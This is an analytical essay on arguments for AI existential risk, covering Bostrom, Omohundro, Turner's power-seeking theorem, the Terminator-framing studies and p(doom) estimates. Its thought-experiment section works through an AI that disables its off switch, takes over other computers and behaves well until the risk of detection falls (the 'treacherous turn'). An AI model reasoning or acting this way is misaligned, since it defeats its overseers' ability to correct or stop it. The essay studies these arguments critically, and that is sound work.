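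*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stresses Bostrom's claim is only that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with a fixed and overriding final goal. His thesis therefore refutes the assumption that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it does not establish how likely any particular AI is to have a harmful goal. Bostrom went further in saying that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. This may be true of an AI whose programmers write its goal into the code. Developers of language models cannot write in either kind of goal, so for these models the likelihood of misalignment depends on what training produces.

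### A machine told only to prove a theorem

Bostrom combined orthogonality with a refined version of Omohundro's drives, which he called instrumental convergence. He listed five means that would serve many different goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Marvin Minsky suggested an example that shows how this could happen without malice. Suppose engineers give an AI the sole goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI understands its own situation and picks the plan most likely to produce a proof. To use invented numbers, it would succeed 60 per cent of the time with its current computers if left alone, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the engineers will switch it off first. If it took over other computers, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

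| Plan | Chance that the engineers stop it | Chance of a proof if they don't | Overall chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as instructed | 5% | 60% | 57% |
| Disable the off switch unnoticed | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Disable the switch and take over other computers unnoticed | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Attempt the same takeover without much skill | 40% | 80% | 48% |

The AI prefers to disable the switch, and it prefers even more to take over other computers as well. It does not hate the engineers. Its calculation includes them only as a 5 per cent risk and leaves out the owners of the other computers.

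The last row shows why the same machine might appear safe for years. While it is likely to get caught, its best plan is to work as instructed. Once the risk of being caught falls below about 29 per cent, takeover becomes the better plan, although its goal has not changed. Bostrom later called this the "treacherous turn". It means that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a safe system would look the same as a dangerous one that was waiting.

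In this example, the bottom three plans would lose their appeal if the engineers also gave the AI a strong enough aversion to deceiving them. Bostrom argued that even an AI with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. This follows if the AI seeks ever greater certainty and can keep checking without giving up anything it cares about. An AI that stops when it is sure enough would not do this. Bostrom also noted that an AI facing rivals of similar power may find that the drawbacks of expansion outweigh the benefits.

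People proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026. This does not test the argument, which is about a system whose only goal is to prove the hypothesis and which can plan against its operators.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the pieces together. If one project's AI improves fast enough, it may gain a lead that no rival can challenge. The orthogonality thesis gives no assurance that its goals will be good, and instrumental convergence gives it reasons to remove threats and take resources. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome. Much therefore depends on speed, which he described with a simple equation:

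dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", the amount of effort each unit of progress takes.

If a team of human researchers supplies a constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises in a straight line. The result changes once the system does the work itself. Suppose its effort is proportional to its intelligence, so that O = cI for some constant c, while R remains constant. Then

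dI/dt = (c/R) × I

and the solution is

I(t) = I₀ × e^(ct/R)

where I₀ is the intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth, like compound interest, with a doubling time of about 0.69 × R/c. If R/c is two years, intelligence doubles every 1.4 years and is about 148 times higher after ten years. If R/c is two days, the same growth takes ten days.

Exponential growth alone is therefore not enough to predict whether there will be an explosion. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, from moderate ones of months or years and fast ones of minutes to days. Constant recalcitrance is compatible with all three. If recalcitrance fell as the system improved, the doubling time would shrink, and if it rose, the doubling time would lengthen.

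The equation is also close to true by definition. Recalcitrance is effort divided by the rate of progress, and nobody has an agreed unit for either effort or intelligence, so all the evidence has to come from estimates of recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak on this point. He expected low recalcitrance mainly because an AI could suddenly exploit stores of unused hardware and written knowledge. But an AI can use up each store only once, and developers may have used up much of both before AI reaches the human level.

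### Hanson's objection: growth that everyone shares

Yudkowsky had already argued with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008 about how fast an AI could improve itself. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's sound-effect word for an AI rapidly overtaking everyone else.

Hanson noted that the world economy had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and thought AI might shorten its doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. But he expected this growth to spread across many firms and countries, as it had before. He thought useful ability comes mostly from a vast number of small discoveries, which people trade, copy and steal, and hardly ever from one great insight that a single team can keep. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer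 mouse, whose laboratory in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools. The laboratory was hugely influential, but it did not race ahead of the rest of the economy.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the most important part of the process, Engelbart's brain, while an AI could improve its own intelligence. He also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet chimpanzees have no share in the growth of the human economy.

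Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. As Hanson would expect, they draw on an immense body of human writing, and several companies sell models of similar ability. But their abilities come from one general method of learning rather than thousands of separately built skills, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Even if Hanson is right about sharing, that does not make people safe, because although a single AI is less likely to take over a world of many competing AIs, those AIs could still be misaligned.

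### LeCun's objection: intelligence without a will to survive

Omohundro had expected people to accept his point about the chess robot and start designing safer systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that a nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, but that at some lectures audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed. Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them among researchers. The comparison does little to answer critics who can say which premise they reject.

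In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved as social animals that competed for status and mates. Machines have no such history, so LeCun and Zador argued that they will not want to survive or rule unless somebody builds those wishes in.

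The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that no such wish is necessary. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently capable robot with no other goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. LeCun answered that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a crude goal without safeguards, and that designers could add objectives that forbid harm and override its other goals.

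Russell is right that self-preservation does not require an instinct, and LeCun is right that designers could in principle give a machine goals that outweigh it. They disagree about whether designers can reliably put the goals they want into a machine. LeCun's answer works best for a system whose designers write its objectives explicitly, which is how he has argued AI should be built. It is weaker for today's language models, which acquire their goals in training.

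### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Other researchers tried to replace thought experiments about chess robots and coffee machines with mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". The best-known result came from Alexander Turner and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

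"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" studied an idealised agent that moves between states of a small world, receives a reward in each and always acts in the best possible way. It defined "power" as roughly how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. For example, an agent at a fork can go left and shut down permanently, or go right and choose any one of three other final states. If the rewards of the four final states are picked at random, treating them all alike, shutdown is the best a quarter of the time and one of the states on the right is the best three-quarters of the time. Most goals therefore make it best to avoid shutdown.

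The general proof uses the same symmetry. For every set of rewards that makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the rewards between states gives three other sets that make a different outcome best. Turner and colleagues showed that under certain symmetries of this kind, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

The theorem counts possible goals, but developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. If they successfully train a system to accept shutdown, its goal belongs to the minority, however large the majority is. The agent in the theorem also behaves perfectly, which no trained system does, and it pursues its reward by definition. A real system may learn to pursue something else, as the video-game agent did when it went to the coin's old position. "Power" in the theorem can mean just having more choices, which need not harm anyone. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli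 extended the result to many agents that do not behave perfectly, but they still counted an agent's possible settings without knowing which ones training would produce. Turner has since cautioned against using the 2021 theorem as evidence about trained systems.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also supposed that an agent's desires were random and asked which choices rationality would then favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and allowing more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the result supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

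A defender can reply that an AI which protects its goals and keeps its options open is already hard to correct. Companies also want agents that finish long and difficult projects, and resources and persistence probably help more with such goals than with random ones. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that almost any goal leads to danger with a claim about the goals that companies actually train into their systems. That claim can be tested by experiments on real models, but not by mathematics alone.

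### Generalising from fictional evidence

More than half the time when Yudkowsky raised the subject of advanced AI, he wrote, the first thing he heard was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He named this habit in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and explained it in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. The error is to draw conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story.

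People treat the *Terminator* films more like a historical case than a prophecy. As Yudkowsky observed, people who had seen them did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", someone else asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened on another planet.

A vivid story distorts a probability judgment partly through its detail. A story has to commit to one version of events. Its author can't write that the hero carried a sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely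 it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

Stories also influence which possibilities people consider. Picking one future out of a million takes about twenty yes-or-no questions, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all of those questions, and even if they firmly answer no, they haven't examined the other futures.

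The error can reassure people as well as frighten them. Skynet's war and John Connor's victory in the *Terminator* films are not evidence that AI would attack people or that people would win. Human heroes beat the machines because audiences enjoy it. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor, would not be much fun to watch, although that outcome may be much more probable than a successful defence against robot warriors. People who dismiss the danger because the films are silly make the same mistake, since a film's quality is not evidence about the size of the risk.

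Yudkowsky once discussed whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone cited a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such a connection and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky retorted that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using fiction to defend a forecast. The chess robot and the paperclip maker are also invented. They can illustrate how a conclusion follows from certain premises, but they are not evidence that the premises are true of any real machine.

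## Do films shape what people believe about AI? Studies from 2014 to 2026

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people argued from film plots as if the events in them had really happened. When organised campaigning about AI risk began a few years later, journalists illustrated their coverage of it with pictures from the same films.

### Terminator pictures in the news

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies, started work in 2014. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes a typical article, with a headline about Stephen Hawking and the rise of the robots above a picture of an evil-looking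 robot carrying a weapon. The institute objects that such articles encourage readers to fear machines becoming conscious or evil. This message was so common that Tegmark (2015), in *CBS takes on AI*, praised a television report simply for avoiding it.

Researchers were still complaining about the Terminator films when *Terminator: Dark Fate* reached cinemas in 2019. According to BBC News' *Why Terminator*, news outlets had used stills from the films even for stories about small technical advances. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said he assumed that such stories were clickbait. The article ended with the question of whether readers would have clicked on it without its photograph of a killer robot. Yoshua Bengio said the films did not fit how AI systems worked and that superintelligent AI was very far off. He now leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which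 covers loss of control, so his claim that superintelligence was very far off has held up less well than his claim about how AI systems worked.

References to the films were much rarer in AI coverage as a whole. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) randomly sampled 64 reports about AI published between 2007 and 2017 by three American newspapers and CNN. Of these, 43 presented AI as a source of social progress and 21 as a danger that might get out of control, with some doing both. Nine mentioned a fictional AI. The Terminator films came up four times, typically in stories about autonomous weapons. This does not contradict Javorsky, whose institute worked on the risks of AI, a small part of the subject. Obozintsev also coded the text of the reports, so a Terminator picture above a sober article would not have counted.

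Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, have been compared to science fiction more than most subjects. Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging* noted that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers, not the groups campaigning for a ban. The imagery has persisted, and AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) describes metallic humanoids that hold guns, press nuclear buttons or march like soldiers, and notes that some recall the Terminator.

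In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner explains why experts and the public both borrow examples from fiction when they think about the dangers of a new technology. People judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come to mind most easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, and there are almost no historical examples of a new technology ending the world.

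### Separating cause from correlation

Many people assume that the films have changed public opinion. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as saying that pop culture has "huge power" over how people think. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, reprints a passage in which Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, more cautiously wonders whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

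Nobody can directly test whether films shape what people believe about AI, because there is no comparable public that has never heard of the Terminator. Surveys can compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. If heavy viewers worry more about AI, the films may be the cause, but people who already distrust machines may also watch more films about dangerous ones.

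Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a picture, a word or a reminder. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what they saw. But a picture seen for a few seconds may add very little to forty years of films, so finding no effect does not prove that the films never had one.

### The "killer robots" experiment

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using film clichés to scare the public. In a 2018 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They also summarised the results in Good Authority.

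The experiment varied the wording and order of its questions. The questions sometimes called the weapons "killer robots" and sometimes used a neutral name. Everyone also said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample saw this list before the questions about weapons, so it reminded them of the films, and the other half saw it afterwards.

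Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of cause because the order of the questions was randomized, but it appeared only in a small subgroup, where flukes are more likely.

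When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. An earlier survey by Carpenter found that the label made no difference to public opinion, although it seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign. The films may therefore influence journalists' choices more than their readers' opinions.

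### Skynet pictures and warnings about the end of humanity

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the Terminator pictures themselves. In March 2020, the researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI and randomly varied what else each person saw. The text was a hopeful sentence about AI making people safer and improving lives, a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. The pictures showed the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly robots, or film villains (the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Marvel's murderous robot Ultron). Some people saw no picture.

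Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

| Text shown | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Warning | 2.41 |

Only the 0.18-point gap between the hopeful sentence and the warning was statistically significant, and it was small, about a sixth of the usual spread between individuals. The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the warning with Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri.

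That half-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest about 0.3 points apart. Bingaman and colleagues call the combined effect small, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. A picture of the Terminator did not turn people against AI on its own, but it seems to have strengthened the message they were reading, which gives campaigners some reason to care about it.

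Obozintsev had tried a similar experiment in 2018 on 176 students, using a newspaper article about software that recognises emotions. The students read a version about its benefits, its dangers, both or neither. The versions made no difference to how safe they thought AI was or how much they worried that it might threaten the human race. The only significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. A result that strong would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, but Obozintsev ran roughly three dozen tests, so one or two such results would be normal even if the articles had no effect.

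The experiment was also too small to rule much out. With 176 students, it had about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found. Its version about dangers described insurers and employers spying on people's moods rather than human extinction.

When Obozintsev asked the students what AI made them think of, most expressed concern about a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Obozintsev suggests that these associations were already so strong that one article could not deepen them.

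### Do science-fiction viewers think differently?

Six months after the experiment with the Skynet pictures, the researchers questioned 1,205 of the same people again. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) uses the two rounds to test whether the amount of science fiction people watched was related to how their views of AI changed.

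In the first round, the researchers had asked everyone for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Eleven per cent named some science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent, named the Terminator or Skynet. Another 56 mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by AI. Many answers were a single word, so these figures show what people think of first, not everything they believe.

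Watching science fiction had no overall link with support for AI in the first round or with change in support by the second. Viewers were also no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger. But people who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable to AI than those who seldom did, after the researchers allowed for earlier views, education, politics and other differences.

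Science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that Brewer and colleagues' model predicted in the second round, on the same 0-to-4 scale.

| Other habit | Does not watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Does not talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
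| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, led fans to see menacing films as exaggerated, while in conversation people talked mostly about the menacing films because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are guesses. The three combinations of habits that they tested explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's views. Asking the same people twice shows whether the habits or the views came first, but it can't rule out an unmeasured trait that makes people both talk about science fiction and turn against AI.

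A later survey of 1,035 Americans also had mixed results. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI-made art, but also more likely to believe that image generators will take jobs (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025, *Artists or art thieves*).

These surveys covered science fiction in general, which includes friendly machines like Data in *Star Trek* as well as Skynet. Their questions were mainly about support for AI, which is not the same as belief in the extinction argument. Someone can want more public money for AI research because they think AI is dangerous.

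### What students in Budapest could imagine

Films might affect which futures people can picture without changing which ones they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for this difference in interviews with 60 students in Budapest. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student thought would really happen.

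Students described bad futures easily. Many named a film, most often *The Terminator*, and about a third used a title in place of a description, expecting the interviewer to know what they meant. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. Some students knew the plots only from jokes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

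Students described the good futures in less detail. They hoped for better healthcare and safer work, but most described little more than an easier version of the present, in which robots cook, clean and wash the dishes. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. One student thought this was because a world where everyone is happy gives a writer less to write about. Vicsek and Pinter call the difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the shortage of hopeful stories about AI.

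The students seldom treated the films as forecasts. Two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought it exaggerated something true. They generally thought the worst futures were unlikely, at least in such an extreme form, and put them 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the films' gloom so much that they became more optimistic about AI.

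In the second round, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of ChatGPT and similar tools. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some felt that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others thought the films were partly right because a machine could already talk fluently.

Vicsek and Pinter's sample was small and unrepresentative. The students were all young, educated and living in one city, and none was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The two rounds involved different people, so some of the change between them may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The study also didn't compare AI with another topic, such as climate or medicine. If the students had found disastrous futures just as easy to describe there, the gap would reflect a general tendency rather than the influence of films about AI.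 The interviews are good evidence that people use films to talk about AI, but weaker evidence that films cause the imagination gap.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to supply the missing stories. According to Scientific American, the institute ran a competition for teams to imagine worlds with friendly AI and helped run a scriptwriting contest. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally well, but its plot still centers on a murder.

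### What warnings about extinction do

Critics of the extinction argument often say it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits.

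Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. People worried much more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading those headlines.

This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction claim, because the samples were large, participants were randomly assigned what to read, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance. It shows that people do not have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide between dangers. It does not settle whether attention to extinction crowds out other subjects in newspapers, research budgets or parliaments, where space, money and time are limited.

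A warning can worry people without moving them to act. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues) tested which messages about AI might persuade 1,063 Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

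Jobs was the highest-scoring theme overall, and children also scored well, while existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Their test did not check any of these explanations.

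The ranking also has limits because people had to choose between messages, so some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether anyone's beliefs had changed, and nobody in the test signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so wording could matter a lot, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental-health theme. The authors work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to demand regulation, so they were looking for useful slogans rather than testing whether the extinction argument is true. They ran the test a year before the warnings of autumn 2026 reached a mass audience.

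The two studies' results are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but people rank AI low among the problems facing their country. Extinction headlines can raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi found, and still be less effective than a message about someone's job.

### Should campaigners reject the comparison?

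People who warn about AI disagree over what to say when someone mentions the Terminator. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast that the films had damaged work on AI risk because audiences picture gun-wielding robots that hate humanity, find this ridiculous, and dismiss the real argument too. In a 2018 interview with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with a Terminator.

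Both remarks appear in an essay by the pseudonymous writer skluug, who disagrees with them. Skluug points out that Skynet attacks to protect itself, not out of hatred, and argues that because the films contain no true superintelligence, the real danger is "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it. Skluug also thinks that denying the resemblance backfires. If a campaigner says the danger is nothing like the film and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the campaigner is hiding something. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* makes a similar argument, but only about Skynet, not the killer androids.

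Skluug is right about the motive, but the films can still mislead. People who picture metal soldiers will look for the danger in robot factories, when it could just as well come from software in a data centre.

The studies give little support to the fear that mentioning the Terminator ruins a serious message. Reminding Americans of the films did not change most people's views on autonomous weapons, and pictures of Skynet alone did not change support for AI. The Budapest students did not find the subject ridiculous, since nearly all of them thought the films contained some truth. Vicsek and Pinter do warn that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like a film plot. However, their interviews suggest that students more often place the danger so far in the future, say 200 years away, that they have no reason to worry about it now.

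There is just as little evidence that campaigners would gain much by embracing the comparison. Skluug cites the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which, according to Toby Ord, helped build political support for tracking asteroids. But astronomers had recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so audiences knew that such collisions happen. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, whose viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Fiction may work best when people already know of a real example of what it dramatises, and there is no such example of a superintelligence taking over.

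The evidence therefore favours campaigners agreeing that Skynet's motive is similar, then correcting the parts about soldiers, survivors and the distant future. Denying any resemblance is less accurate, and no study shows that it is more persuasive.

None of these experiments compared the two replies directly. Researchers could give the same warning about AI to three randomly assigned groups, telling one that the danger resembles Skynet, telling another that it is nothing like Skynet, and not mentioning films to the third. They would need to ask how likely people think the danger is and how soon they expect it, as well as whether they support AI.

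## How likely is extinction? Estimates from 2021 to 2026

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declared in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among its signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

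The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a signature doesn't show what kind of disaster the signer had in mind or how likely they thought it was. One signer, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later described a slow, "accumulative" path to catastrophe. Researchers call a person's estimate of the risk their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, where "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of control or a very large disaster.

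### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a detailed estimate by splitting the question into six claims about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Each probability in the table assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
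| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
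| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. The incentives are strong because planning helps with so many tasks, but a collection of narrow tools might do the same work. Alignment looks hard because developers select systems for their behaviour without directly controlling their objectives, but tests should expose many problems, and companies have reasons to avoid selling a dangerous product. He gave the fifth claim only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of defeating humanity.

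The result is sensitive to the probabilities given to the claims. It rises to about 21 per cent if the third and fifth claims each go from 40 to 80 per cent, and falls to about 1.3 per cent if both drop to 20 per cent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the claims gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new values for the six claims.

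Setting the first two claims to 100 per cent, while keeping Carlsmith's other numbers, still gives a result just under 10 per cent. A much higher figure requires more pessimism about alignment or about how people would respond to failures, so faster progress in AI is not enough to produce one.

The 5 per cent is also not an estimate of extinction by the five-step argument, because Carlsmith put less weight on recursive self-improvement than earlier writers had, and people who have permanently lost power may still be alive. Redwood Research guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. Multiplying that by Carlsmith's 5.4 per cent for a permanent loss of power gives about a 1.4 per cent chance of extinction.

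### Does multiplication make the answer too low?

A common objection to this kind of calculation is what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any claim a probability near 100 per cent, so an argument with more steps tends to come out less likely. Six claims at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent. If someone splits each claim in two and gives every part 90 per cent, the answer drops to 28 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new.

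People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier claims have come true. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then tests, laws and warnings have failed badly, and the next safeguard is more likely to fail than it appears today.

Carlsmith accepted that these biases are possible but replied that a shorter argument can hide steps without removing them. He also recast the argument as three claims with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. This is a weak check because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He agreed that a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true, and thought this might add a percentage point or two.

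He also had doubts in the other direction, because very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Multiplying probabilities at least makes each added detail lower the overall probability, whereas the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman questioned gave a higher probability when a detail was added.

### Counting the ways to survive

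Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead from the ways humanity could survive. They treat the four "survival stories" already described (scientific barriers, a ban, AI goals that leave people alive, and reliable oversight) as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the layers' chances of failure, each time assuming that the earlier layers have failed. The table shows the chance of success that five imaginary people give each layer, and the resulting p(doom).

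| Person | Barriers | Ban | AI's goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The three philosophers reject the strong optimist's numbers because they think every layer has serious weaknesses. Competing countries and companies will find it hard to agree on a ban. Oversight depends on human supervisors and off switches, which sometimes fail. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. Even someone who gives barriers and a ban together an 80 per cent chance of working needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that one of the other two layers will work to keep the total risk below 5 per cent. Optimists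 therefore have to commit to a number, but 75 per cent is not obviously unreasonable, and a critic with good reasons for it can accept the calculation and still think the danger is small.

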